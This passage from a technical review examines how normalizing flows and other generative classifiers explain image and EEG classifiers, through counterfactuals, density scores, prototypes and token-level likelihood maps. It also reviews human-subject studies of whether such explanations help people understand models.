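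### Adding a flow to an ordinary classifier

Much of this work doesn't require the classifier itself to be a flow. Several groups train a flow alongside an unchanged embedding-based classifier.

In *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020), Rombach, Esser and Ommer use a flow to find what an embedding leaves out. An autoencoder first compresses each picture into a code detailed enough to rebuild it. A flow then converts this code into a second code v, taking the classifier's embedding as an extra input. Maximum likelihood training pushes v towards a standard Gaussian for every embedding, so that v contains only what the embedding lacks. One can then hold the embedding fixed, draw several values of v, and turn each into a picture. The embedding contains the features that stay the same across these pictures and lacks those that vary.

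They applied this to FaceNet, a face recognition network. Its deeper layers increasingly ignored head pose, as they should, but glasses stayed visible at every layer, so FaceNet seems to treat glasses as part of a person's identity. As a further check, they edited portraits and measured how far FaceNet's embeddings moved. The embeddings were especially sensitive to glasses and gender.

They also examined ResNet-50, which other researchers had suspected of relying on texture. The flow generated recognisable pictures of an object from the embedding of a patch of its texture. When they changed a picture's texture but kept its shapes, the generated pictures no longer showed the object. With embeddings from a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures, the generated pictures kept the shapes.

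Esser and colleagues use a flow to convert an embedding into parts that each represent one concept, plus a leftover part for everything else. They train the flow on pairs of pictures that share a concept, such as the same digit in different colours. The part for that concept must be similar across the pair, while the other parts may differ. Because the flow is invertible, one can change a single part, convert the result back into an embedding, and see how the classifier responds.

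A classifier trained on randomly coloured digits changed its predictions when the digit part of the embedding was changed, but hardly did when the colour part was changed. The right answer is only partly known here, because colour was useless for the task but the classifier could still have learned some dependence on it. The same analysis found that a ResNet-50 trained on animal faces was sensitive to roundness but not to greyness. The method partly addresses Jain and colleagues' complaint that a flow's coordinates mix up properties. Users can define a concept by drawing two sketches that differ in it, and an image-styling program then generates the training pairs. The flow can also split an embedding into independent parts without such examples, but people then have to work out what each part means.

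### Searching in a flow's coordinates

*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (2024), by Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, comes closest to producing a flow's counterfactuals for an ordinary classifier. The usual search for a counterfactual changes an image's pixels in the direction that most increases the target class's probability, and it tends to produce adversarial noise. The paper's explanation is that real pictures lie close to a thin curved surface in pixel space. Training examples all lie near that surface, so the classifier's gradients away from it are poorly determined.

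Their method converts the picture to a latent code z with a flow, changes z to increase the target probability, and then converts the code back. If A is the Jacobian of f⁻¹ and g is the classifier's gradient in pixel space, a small step changes the picture by a multiple of

A Aᵀ g

The factor A Aᵀ shrinks changes in directions where real pictures hardly vary. In a linear flow, it equals the covariance of the pictures. If pictures vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the factor makes the gradient's component in the second direction 10,000 times weaker relative to its component in the first.

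Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on portraits by switching a classifier's output from "not blond" to "blond". The pixel search produced noise, while the latent search changed the hair. Other simple classifiers mostly classified the latent edits as blond too, but not the noisy pictures, and the pictures nearest to the latent edits were mostly of blond people. In pixel space, adversarial pictures were about as close to the training pictures as real ones were, but in latent space they were farther away. For very large pictures, the researchers replace the flow with generative models that are only approximately invertible, so even an exact inverse isn't essential.

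The method can also change features that the classifier does not use. In the lipstick example, multiplying the gradient (1, 0) by the covariance gives (1, 0.8), the same edit as before. To learn which features the classifier depends on, one has to check whether its decision still changes when a correlated feature is held fixed.

A case from medicine passes this check. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, studied a system that finds ovarian follicles in rat tissue and sorts them into two stages. Pathologists distinguish the stages by counting layers of one kind of cell. Heatmaps suggested that the system used a different method but didn't show which one. The researchers then trained a classifier on masked pictures of single follicles and made counterfactuals with Dombrowski's method. Some edits changed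 the classifier's decision from the early stage to the later one by enlarging the follicle without adding any cells, so size alone was enough to change this classifier's decision.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain why a heatmap can miss such a fault. If every circle in a dataset is twice as large as every square, a classifier might tell them apart by size, but a heatmap would only highlight the object. A counterfactual would show a larger square or a smaller circle.

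Keeping the flow separate preserves the original classifier's accuracy but makes counterfactuals harder to find. In a flow classifier, encoding x̂ returns exactly the shifted code, so one can calculate the new posterior before making the picture. With a separate classifier, one has to search step by step and check each result, and the search can fail. The explanation also depends on what a second model has learned about realistic pictures. If the classifier reacts to faint noise that the flow has learned to suppress, the counterfactuals will not show that weakness. Rombach and colleagues also use an autoencoder, whose decoder may fail to reproduce something recorded in the embedding.

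### Density as a score for plausibility

All of these methods use the exact density to train the flow, but their explanations don't use its value. Three more recent methods do, mainly to measure how plausible a counterfactual is.

Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, look for an edited input x′ that stays close to the original, changes the classifier's decision to class y′, and satisfies

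p(x′|y′) ≥ δ

A separate flow supplies the density, and the threshold δ is the median density of the training data. The tests covered seven tabular datasets and three kinds of classifier. With logistic regression, at least 99% of the method's counterfactuals passed the threshold on every dataset, while no competing method got above 79% on any. However, the method often made larger edits. On a dataset of small digit images, the total change was 8.27, compared with 2.47 for ordinary gradient search.

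A high pass rate is weak evidence of realism, because the method optimises the same density that the test measures. Since δ is a median, about half of the training data would fail the test. One competing method, which builds its counterfactuals from existing cases, has pass rates of 49% and 54% on two of the datasets, about the rate expected for real data. A pass rate near 100% therefore means that the counterfactuals are more typical than real examples, which does not make them more realistic.

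Independent measures gave mixed results. A standard outlier score for the counterfactuals was close to its normal value of 1 on most of the datasets, but in the tens of millions on two. Most competing methods also had extreme scores on those two datasets, and a second outlier test rated the counterfactuals as normal.

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses density to find counterfactuals that should remain valid if the classifier changes. Its flow takes as input how much several models agree, and the method searches for an edit that has high density at every acceptable level of agreement.

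*Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) applies the density score to images. It explains the decisions of a ResNet-34 that recognises smiles. It computes the density on an autoencoder's codes because flows on raw pixels may capture local correlations more than content. The results below are for three methods, all of which always changed the decision. Perceptual distance measures how different the edited face looks from the original.

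| Method | Log density (higher is more probable) | Perceptual distance (lower is closer) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE, no density score | −1,909 | 0.952 | 442.7 |
| New method, with density score | −1,951 | 0.210 | 124.3 |
| CLARITY, no density score | −2,210 | 0.244 | 105.0 |

Measuring density on an autoencoder's codes instead of pixels did not make it a reliable guide to realism here. REVISE has the highest density and by far the worst pictures, while CLARITY has the lowest density and the best FID. Lenkiewicz and colleagues emphasise that their method has a much higher density than CLARITY, but its good results must owe something to the other parts of its objective, one of which directly penalises perceptual distance.

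The newest method, *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), does not use the density score. It trains a continuous flow to change a picture gradually from one class to another, and an ordinary classifier checks that the change is towards the target class. Training pairs each picture with a similar one from the target class, and the flow learns the direction from one to the other. Sevellec and colleagues report that the edits are at least as realistic as those of earlier methods and take much less computation. The flow starts from pictures instead of a Gaussian, so it has no known base density from which to calculate a likelihood.

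## Comparisons with prototype networks and with token-by-token likelihood maps

Most of the comparisons so far are between flows and ordinary networks whose decisions are explained afterwards. Prototype networks are a harder comparison because their explanations are part of the decision. Carmichael and colleagues report results for ProtoFlow, their flow-based prototype network, alongside results for embedding-based prototype networks.

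### Prototypes as distributions

In ProtoPNet, a prototype network, each prototype is a single point in the embedding space. ProtoPNet moves this point to the embedding of the most similar training example and shows that example. Carmichael and colleagues object that one point doesn't show which properties matter. A prototype of a blue jay might stand for its colour, its shape or the texture of its feathers.

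ProtoFlow makes each prototype a Gaussian in the latent space. Each class normally has ten prototypes, each with its own mean, variances and weight, and the class density is their weighted sum. All classes share one flow, so the Jacobian term still cancels from the posterior. To display a prototype, one draws several codes from its Gaussian and runs the flow backwards on them. Properties shared by the resulting images belong to the prototype.

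Carmichael and colleagues build ProtoFlow on DenseFlow, starting from weights trained on ImageNet. DenseFlow adds random numbers to a picture's representation as it passes through the layers, so the same picture gets a different code each time. Its log-likelihood is therefore an estimate, which they average over 100 passes. Strictly speaking, ProtoFlow lacks an exact likelihood, though they criticize other generative models for lacking one.

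A diversity loss keeps the prototypes of a class apart. The usual measure of separation is 1 − B, where B is the overlap between two Gaussians, but it fails in high dimensions. If two Gaussians with unit variances have means that differ by 0.5 in each of 3,072 dimensions, their overlap is e⁻⁹⁶, so 1 − B is almost exactly 1 and barely changes as the means move further apart. Carmichael and colleagues instead use 1 − B^(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. In the example this is about 0.03, and it still rises noticeably as the means move apart.

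Even so, most of the prototypes are unnecessary. Removing those with small weights discards 78% of the prototypes on CIFAR-10 and lowers accuracy only from 91.54% to 91.13%. On CIFAR-100 it discards 89.9%, leaving about one per class, and accuracy falls by 0.17 percentage points. On MNIST, however, discarding 54% lowers accuracy by three points. Another score measures how evenly pictures spread over the prototypes. If each class used only one of its ten prototypes, the score would be 0.50 with ten classes and 0.67 with a hundred. ProtoFlow scores 0.503 and 0.666, so in practice it is close to the model of Izmailov and colleagues, which has one Gaussian per class.

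### ProtoFlow beside its rivals

The table shows results on CIFAR-10. The vision transformer is a large embedding-based classifier with no built-in explanation.

| Model | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoFlow | 91.54% | 3.95 |
| IB-INN, β = ∞ | 91.28% | 17.3 |
| IB-INN, β = 1 | 89.73% | 5.25 |
| Flow of Fetaya and colleagues | 84.00% | 3.53 |
| ProtoPNet | 84.9% | – |
| Vision transformer | 99.50% | – |

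Two other prototype networks, both embedding-based, score 84.6% and 85.3%, at least six points below ProtoFlow. But those figures come from earlier papers, and ProtoFlow benefited from ImageNet training and from averaging its predictions over five altered copies of each picture.

On photographs of 200 bird species, the order reverses, with ProtoFlow reaching 50.58% and ProtoPNet 76.42%. ProtoFlow used pictures 64 pixels wide, the largest that the available DenseFlow models accept, while ProtoPNet used pictures 224 pixels wide. Resolution may therefore explain as much of the gap as the type of model does. ProtoFlow also wasn't always a good density model. On a dataset of flowers it needed 13.5 bits per dimension, well above the 8 bits that a uniform model needs.

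Carmichael and colleagues chose not to build on the IB-INN because they couldn't reproduce its ImageNet results. They measured 25.30% accuracy at β = 1, compared with the 67.30% published by Mackowiak and colleagues, and 0.12% at β = 8, compared with 74.59%. Only the model trained purely to classify came close to its published accuracy, at 74.40%. An accuracy of 0.12% is about what guessing would give, which suggests a fault in the released files or code, though ten more rounds of training didn't fix it. Chen and colleagues also measured low accuracy for the β = 1 model, 51.12% on an easier 100-class test. The discrepancy matters for explanation as well as accuracy because the low-β models supplied the best evidence that density training makes heatmaps more local.

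ProtoFlow is also poorly calibrated. On photographs of pet breeds, it is right 53.58% of the time, and its confidence differs from its accuracy by 45.9 percentage points on average. If that gap comes entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence is about 99%. Readers can't use a posterior that is nearly always 0 or 1 to see which decisions were close.

Izmailov and colleagues explain why their own model, which has randomly placed class means, is overconfident. In D dimensions, a typical latent code has a squared distance of D from its own class mean and 3D from another. With D = 3,072, the log-odds between the two classes are about 3,072, so the model is almost certain of its prediction. They correct this by fitting a single variance for all the Gaussians on held-out images, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged and cuts the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 0.108 to 0.038.

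Only one of ProtoFlow's explanation scores measures faithfulness. To map which parts of a picture resemble a prototype, Carmichael and colleagues paste one small patch at a time into the average training image and compute the latent density under that prototype. They then start from a random image and restore the picture's pixels, starting with those ranked highest in the resulting heatmap. The density rises much faster than when they restore the pixels in random order.

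That test is easy to pass, and no embedding-based classifier was given it. The heatmap also uses only one prototype, so a patch can score well because it raises the density under every class. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that the method is post hoc, like ProtoPNet's own heatmaps, because each latent code depends on the whole picture. Their separate robustness score measures the share of pictures whose most likely prototype stays the same when noise is added. It ranges from 0.88 to 0.995, but a model that relied on the wrong features could score equally well.

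### When an exact inverse gives noise

How a prototype looks depends heavily on training. Carmichael and colleagues trained ProtoFlow with and without a loss that encourages it to put altered copies of a picture in the same class. With the loss, the latent means became fairly recognisable pictures, but random samples from the same Gaussians became noise. Without it, the means were blurry, but the samples looked like real members of the class.

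A mean can mislead because typical samples lie far from it, about 55 units away for a unit Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. The flow's inverse shows exactly what picture corresponds to a latent point, but that point may be unlike the code of any training image. Carmichael and colleagues sample only from a region around the mean to get presentable pictures from the first version. Those pictures don't show that the rest of the Gaussian produces noise.

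Peters had encountered a similar problem in a 2022 master's thesis, which Carmichael and colleagues cite. Prototypes taken from a flow's latent space looked like noise, so Peters instead showed the nearest training examples, which are the same kind of picture that an embedding-based prototype network provides.

### Changing one activation

One can also run a flow backwards from a layer in the middle. Izmailov and colleagues use this to study what individual activations represent. They take a picture x forward to layer ℓ, change one activation, and invert the result:

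x(α) = f_ℓ⁻¹(f_ℓ(x) + α σ_c δ_c)

Here f_ℓ is the flow up to that layer, δ_c selects an activation in channel c, σ_c is the channel's standard deviation and α sets the size of the change. The flow produces these pictures fast enough to explore interactively, whereas making similar pictures for an ordinary network usually requires a slow search.

Their published example shows four CIFAR-10 pictures and one channel. The channel seems to respond to green and to blank strips at the left edge. The strips appeared in training because the researchers randomly shifted pictures sideways. Finding a channel that responds to an artefact of training is useful, but they don't test whether the channel affects the classification.

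The edited picture can also misrepresent what an activation depends on. Suppose a layer computes a₁ = x₁ and a₂ = x₁ + x₂. Raising a₁ by 1 while holding a₂ fixed raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1, so the picture changes in x₂ even though a₁ doesn't depend on x₂.

### Class prototypes and medical knowledge

Brain recordings allow a better check, because doctors already know some of the signs that separate the classes. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In *Deep Invertible Networks for EEG-based brain-signal decoding*, Schirrmeister and Ball (2019) trained an invertible network to classify EEG recordings as right-hand movement or rest. They then converted each class's latent mean into a signal.

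The signal for hand movement had weaker alpha waves on the left side of the head, as expected, but also an unexpected difference in baseline voltage. Changing single latent coordinates gave results that were harder to interpret. The network was right 82.9% of the time, compared with about 93% for ordinary networks. It learned by matching generated signals to real ones according to the distance between them, not by maximising likelihood. Producing the class prototypes therefore required the network's inverse and the class means, but not likelihood training.

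In *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG* (2025), Schirrmeister and Ball applied a later version to diagnosis, using 2,993 hospital recordings labelled as normal or pathological. The flow received two seconds of signal at a time from 21 electrodes. They added a classification loss because the label accounts for about one bit of a signal that needs at least 2,688 bits, as explained in *Invertible Networks*, a chapter of Schirrmeister's thesis. The flow was 85.5% accurate, within the range of 83.4% to 86.2% that another chapter, *Understanding Pathology Decoding With Invertible Networks*, reports for four ordinary networks.

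The prototypes matched several known signs. For example, the healthy one had stronger alpha waves at the back of the head. To study electrodes separately, the researchers searched for a signal at one electrode that would make a class probable regardless of what the others recorded. For the pathological class, they found large slow waves at the temples, an established marker of disease. At several electrodes they found no such signal, perhaps because the flow relied on those electrodes in combination with others.

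The prototypes also differed at frequencies below 0.5 cycles per second over the forehead, which the researchers hadn't expected. An ordinary spectral analysis confirmed that healthy recordings have more activity there. The researchers suggest that patients may move their eyes less, in which case the difference comes from the eyes and not the brain. They write that they would probably not have looked at these frequencies without the prototypes.

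This is good evidence that prototypes can suggest hypotheses about the data, but weaker evidence about the classifier, because a class mean can include differences that the classifier ignores, as in the lipstick example. A new flow trained only on the slow frequencies reached 75.4%, so those frequencies carry information about the diagnosis. Removing them from the original flow's input would have shown whether that flow used them.

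Schirrmeister and Ball also trained a small embedding-based network to imitate the flow. It reduces each recording to 64 numbers, each measuring how closely a weighted mixture of electrode signals resembles one waveform, and then applies a linear layer. It agreed with the flow on 88.8% of test recordings and diagnosed 82.6% correctly, about three points below the flow's accuracy. It offered a more complete explanation than the flow, since all its waveforms and weights fit on one chart. When trained on the slow frequencies, it also isolated the forehead signal more clearly than the flow's prototypes did.

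### Splitting the likelihood token by token

Prototypes and edited activations make no direct use of the likelihood's value, but the maps of Chen and colleagues do. By the chain rule of probability, their classifier's log-likelihood is a sum with one term for each of a picture's 680 tokens:

log p(x|y) = Σ_i log p(r_i | r_<i, y)

Here r_i is a token and r_<i stands for the tokens on coarser grids, which the model predicts first. Running the model without a label gives a similar sum for log p(x). Subtracting the two gives each token's mutual information with the class:

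TMI_i(y) = log p(r_i | r_<i, y) − log p(r_i | r_<i)

By Bayes' rule, these values should add up to log p(y|x) − log p(y), which is how much the picture raises the log-probability of the class.

The subtraction removes whatever is equally hard to predict with or without the label. If a token in a patch of sky has probability 0.001 in both cases, it lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 but adds nothing to the map. A token for a beak might have probability 0.02 given the label "heron" and 0.005 without it, so its value is log 4, or about 1.4. With 100 equally common classes, a picture can raise the log-probability of a class by at most log 100, or 4.6, so the beak would matter a great deal.

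In practice the total may not match exactly, because the pass without a label is not constrained to equal the average over classes. Comparing two classes avoids this because the unlabelled term cancels. The difference between their maps then adds up to the log-odds, as it does for the flow's difference heatmaps.

The order of prediction also affects the map. If a coarse token already reveals the bird's species, a later fine token that confirms the species gets a value near zero because it is redundant. A value near zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the token's part of the picture is irrelevant.

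Chen and colleagues used insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, to compare the maps with LIME and SHAP, two general methods that estimate importance by switching parts of the input on and off. They tested the classifier before and after fine-tuning it to raise the likelihood under the correct label and lower it under wrong ones.

| Classifier and score | LIME | SHAP | Token map |
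|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, insertion (higher is better) | 0.979 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| Before fine-tuning, deletion (lower is better) | 0.192 | 0.432 | 0.346 |
| After fine-tuning, insertion | 0.939 | 0.902 | 0.944 |
| After fine-tuning, deletion | 0.614 | 0.746 | 0.605 |

LIME clearly performs best before fine-tuning, and the token map performs best by a very small margin afterwards. Chen and colleagues say that fine-tuning makes the maps focus more on the object. But the deletion scores of all three methods got worse, so removing a few important tokens reduced the classifier's confidence less than before.

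In the test, Chen and colleagues compute all the terms of the log-likelihood once, then include or leave out individual terms without removing anything from the picture. A "deleted" token therefore still influences the predictions for finer tokens. This avoids feeding the model strange inputs, but it tests whether a map ranks the terms of a sum correctly, not whether the decision would change if that part of the picture were different. All three methods also explain the same generative classifier, so the scores can't show whether it is easier to explain than a ResNet.

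The tokens are unstable. When Chen and colleagues added slight noise to the encoder's output before converting it to tokens, the rebuilt picture looked the same, but 69% of the tokens changed. Two pictures that a person can't tell apart could therefore get different maps. Chen and colleagues don't measure how much the maps change, and some of the new tokens may encode nearly the same thing as the old ones. But the instability did affect classification, since averaging the likelihood over ten noisy copies raised accuracy from 83.30% to 88.26% before fine-tuning. Averaging the maps in the same way would be a sensible precaution.

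The full method is 89.32% accurate, compared with 91.90% for ResNet-50, and takes over a thousand times as much computation. Larger versions generate better pictures but classify worse. Before fine-tuning, their accuracy falls from 83.30% to 64.96% as size increases. Chen and colleagues think that larger models can predict the fine tokens well even from a wrong label, so a map would have less class information to show at each token.

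An autoregressive flow, which transforms each value using the earlier ones, allows the same split without tokens. If a single layer computes z_i = (x_i − m_i) exp(−s_i), where m_i and s_i depend on the earlier values and the class, then

log p(x|y) = Σ_i [log N(z_i; 0, 1) − s_i]

Each bracket is exactly log p(x_i | x_<i, y), so one can subtract the same term without the class, log p(x_i | x_<i). Rescaling x_i changes both terms equally, so the map stays the same. TARFlow is less convenient because it stacks several such layers and reverses the order of the patches between them. Its log-likelihood is still a sum over positions, but the term at each position is no longer the log-probability of that patch given the earlier ones.

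### Giving the coordinates a meaning

Splitting the likelihood over a picture doesn't show what the flow's latent coordinates mean, and training doesn't determine their meaning. If the latent space of a flow with unit-variance Gaussians is rotated along with the class means, all the distances stay the same. A rotation also has a determinant of 1, so every likelihood and posterior is unchanged. But each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, so if one coordinate represented colour, an equally good flow would spread colour over many.

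In *Fractal Flow*, Zhang and Ma (2025) try to add structure with a topic model, a statistical method that normally groups documents by subject. Each topic sets the variances of the latent coordinates, and within a topic each coordinate follows a mixture of Gaussians with fixed means. They also split the flow's layers into modules that work on small areas first and larger ones later, and penalise changes between successive steps so that people can follow the transformation.

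The topic model barely changed the density scores, which went from 1.77 to 1.76 bits per dimension on MNIST and from 3.04 to 3.03 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The modular layers improved the scores to 1.20 and 2.45, but part of that gain came from switching to convolutional subnetworks.

The evidence for interpretability consists of sample pictures. Without using labels, the model learned topics that separated shoes from clothes and grouped some finer styles, though trousers sometimes appeared among other clothes and the model missed some categories. Zhang and Ma could have used Fashion-MNIST's labels to measure how well the topics match the categories, but they don't report such a score.

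Jain and colleagues use labels for the properties they want to control. In DECAFS, a small network turns each property, such as shape or size, into a number t_i, and the model combines these numbers as

z_d = exp(Σ_i t_i A_i)

where each A_i is a learned matrix. A penalty encourages the matrices to commute, meaning that A_i A_j = A_j A_i. When they do, the exponential separates into one factor per property, so changing one property leaves the factors for the others alone. Another network then combines z_d with a second code for properties that can't vary independently, and adversarial training makes the result resemble the flow's own latent codes. This last network can mix the properties again, so the algebra alone doesn't guarantee that they stay separate in the final picture.

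Jain and colleagues report better results for DECAFS than for StyleGAN, a leading image generator of another type, on MNIST and dSprites. dSprites suits the question well because its 737,280 drawings of simple shapes vary in shape, size, rotation and two coordinates of position, and these properties are known for every drawing. But the five properties are independent by design, unlike those of photographs, and the model receives them as labels. The test therefore shows how well DECAFS generates images with specified properties, not whether it can discover which properties a classifier uses. Its generator also has no inverse, so it can turn a list of properties into a picture but can't recover from a photograph the properties that decided its class.

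## What people learn from a flow's explanations

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether a flow's counterfactual images help people tell what the model relies on. They planted biases in a set of artificial pictures, trained a flow on them, and asked people which features the model used.

### Animals with planted biases

The pictures show two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended. The other pair points inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy, with its position measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48, so the legs don't identify the animal between those values. The picture generator, which *Two4Two* (2021) introduced, also varies the colour of the animal and the background, the shape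 of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), and the animal's posture.

Sixt and colleagues made two of these attributes depend on the class. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped to tell them apart. Farther from the ambiguous range, colour gradually became random. Animals with clearly inward legs mostly had cubic blocks and those with clearly outward legs mostly had round ones, but shape was random in the ambiguous range. A classifier that identified the leg position perfectly would therefore gain nothing from shape. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

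The model was a version of Glow with 261 million parameters, and it classified 96.7% of test pictures correctly. It had a linear layer on top of its latent code instead of a Gaussian for each class, so it didn't classify pictures by comparing class likelihoods. The researchers trained it partly on likelihood so that inverting its codes would produce realistic pictures.

A trained model may ignore a bias in its data, so the researchers tested which attributes this one used by changing them one at a time and counting how often the prediction flipped. Changing the legs flipped the prediction 41.7% of the time, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for shape and 2.6% for background.

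Shape and background are close on this measure, and bending the animal flipped 3.6% of predictions, nearly as many as changing its shape. Shape differs from the other two because its effect has a more consistent direction. A straight-line relationship with the attribute explains 93% of the variation in the model's response for legs, 75% for colour and 31% for shape, but less than 1% for background and bending. Rounder blocks tended to push the model towards Stretchy, while a redder background could push it either way. The answer key, which the researchers fixed in advance, therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant and background and posture as irrelevant. Anyone who called the background relevant was wrong by this key, even though the background did affect some decisions.

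### Three displays of one model

Each participant saw one of three displays of the same network:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 ordinary pictures in five columns, sorted by the model's output from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other.
- The counterfactual display had the same layout, but each row showed one animal changing gradually as its latent code moved along the classifier's weights.
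- The concept display highlighted regions of example pictures that activated patterns found automatically inside the network.

Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the model and explained their answers in writing.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data. In a preliminary study to check that the baseline left room for improvement, only 49% of the 43 usable participants recognised that colour mattered. The researchers kept 192 of the main study's 240 participants, removing those who had copied and pasted answers or seriously misunderstood the task. The table compares their answers with how the counterfactuals changed each attribute, as measured by a separate network trained to predict the attributes from a picture.

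| Attribute | Average change in counterfactuals | Correct, counterfactuals | Correct, sorted grid | Correct, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 0.662 | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 0.440 | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape | 0.624 | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | 0.045 | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 0.003 to 0.186 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | – | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

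Overall, counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the sorted grid (P = 0.441). Their lead of 3.7 percentage points is about a fifth of one question per person. The lead also depends on who was excluded, because the researchers removed 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals but only 9 of the 80 who saw the grid. If the removed people were counted and had all guessed, both groups would have averaged about 77%.

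Counterfactuals helped people recognise that legs and colour mattered, but more of the people who saw them wrongly judged the background relevant. All three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons.

The gain on colour is the best evidence that the inverse helps people. Colour varied so widely within each class that its relevance was hard to spot in a grid of unrelated animals. One participant who saw the grid dismissed colour because "there are blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals", apparently expecting a relevant attribute to separate the classes perfectly. A counterfactual row keeps the same animal throughout, so a change of colour is easier to see.

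### Why the background misled people

The same feature of the display exposed a small flaw, which is that the edits changed the background by 0.045 on average, about a fifteenth of the change in the legs. Of the participants who saw counterfactuals, 29 wrote that the background didn't change. Another 21 noticed a change, of whom 12 concluded that the background mattered and 9 thought the change was too slight to matter. Of the 62 people, 49 (79.0%) answered correctly, so the faint change accounts for nearly all of the 13 wrong answers.

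On FakeMNIST, the flow's edits had no measurable effect on the unrelated digit. But the Two4Two result shows that people may treat even a slight change to an unrelated feature as evidence. Sixt and colleagues recommend developing counterfactuals that alter only relevant attributes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) goes further and recommends counterfactuals that ideally change one concept each, with enough variety to cover everything the model uses.

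The edits changed shape more than colour, although colour had more influence on the model. The lipstick example suggests that this happened because shape differed strongly between the classes, so moving a picture towards the other class changed its shape even if the classifier relied on shape only a little. The study's questions couldn't reveal this problem because participants only had to call shape relevant, which it was. If they had ranked the attributes by the size of the visible change, they would have put shape above colour. Changing one attribute at a time would also address this problem.

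Participants using the concept display did worse than guessing on every attribute. Many expected it to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, but it often highlighted the whole animal, which made it hard to tell whether the legs, colour or shape mattered. Flow heatmaps also mark regions, so they might cause the same confusion, but the study didn't include them.

None of the three displays included a likelihood. They all described the same invertible network, so the results compare ways of explaining a flow and can't show whether people understand a flow better than an embedding-based classifier.

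### How people read explanations of ordinary classifiers

Human studies of embedding-based classifiers show what a flow would have to improve on. The broadest comparison, *HIVE* by Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), had 950 participants and covered four methods: Grad-CAM heatmaps, BagNet (Brendel and Bethge's patch-based classifier), and the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 66.0% to 75.6% of the correct predictions, depending on the method, but also 53.6% to 67.2% of the incorrect ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. When the model had classified the bird correctly, they succeeded 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with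 ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. When the model was wrong, their success rate with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%.

The BagNet results matter most for flows because the posterior heatmaps of Mackowiak and colleagues, like BagNet's heatmaps, add up to the model's output. BagNet chooses the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so the maps contain everything needed to identify its choice. Yet participants shown four maps for a correctly classified bird identified the model's choice only 50.4% of the time. People may find it just as hard to compare the totals of a flow's heatmaps by eye.

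With prototypes, the problem was that people's similarity ratings for pairs of image parts barely correlated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). ProtoPNet did no better. People might not agree with ProtoFlow's density-based similarity scores either.

Two papers criticize parts of this design. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hides the activation values that prototype models use. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) objects that simplifying the more complex explanations for participants makes the comparison between methods unfair.

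Colin and colleagues tested whether people could learn to predict a model's output. Their 1,150 participants studied pictures with the model's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its output on new pictures without heatmaps. One model told huskies from wolves largely by the background. By the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no heatmaps. Several explanation methods helped people predict a leaf classifier's output, but none helped with a ResNet-50 that often confused two kinds of fox.

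The researchers suggest that a heatmap shows where to look but not what matters there. Someone who knows that a model uses a fox's ears still doesn't know which ear shape it associates with which species. A counterfactual could show the ear changing shape, so explaining fine distinctions is a promising use for a flow's inverse. Colin and colleagues also found that heatmaps with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and possibly less useful. So high scores on such tests, like those Chen and colleagues report for their token maps, don't establish that an explanation will help people.

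Even an explanation designed to give away the answer may not help much. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested artificial saliency maps that followed simple rules and strongly indicated the correct response. People with machine-learning experience used them to decide which of two models would classify a picture correctly. They were right 75.6% of the time with these maps and 67.8% without any, a difference that wasn't significant in this small study. The maps did help people describe the models. One of the models actually detected cars and other vehicles, and 41.7% of those who saw the artificial maps mentioned its mistakes on pictures of vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those who saw no maps.

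Participants in the Two4Two study also had the advantage of questions that named the five attributes to consider. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, gave 200 people explanations of dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted signal such as a tag or a blurred background. None of the three kinds of explanation helped participants detect the problem unless they already knew about the possible signals, and even then only a concept method helped, and only for visible signals. A person looking at flow counterfactuals without a list of attributes might therefore do worse than the 84.5% in the Two4Two study, although a visible edit could also draw attention to something nobody had thought to ask about.

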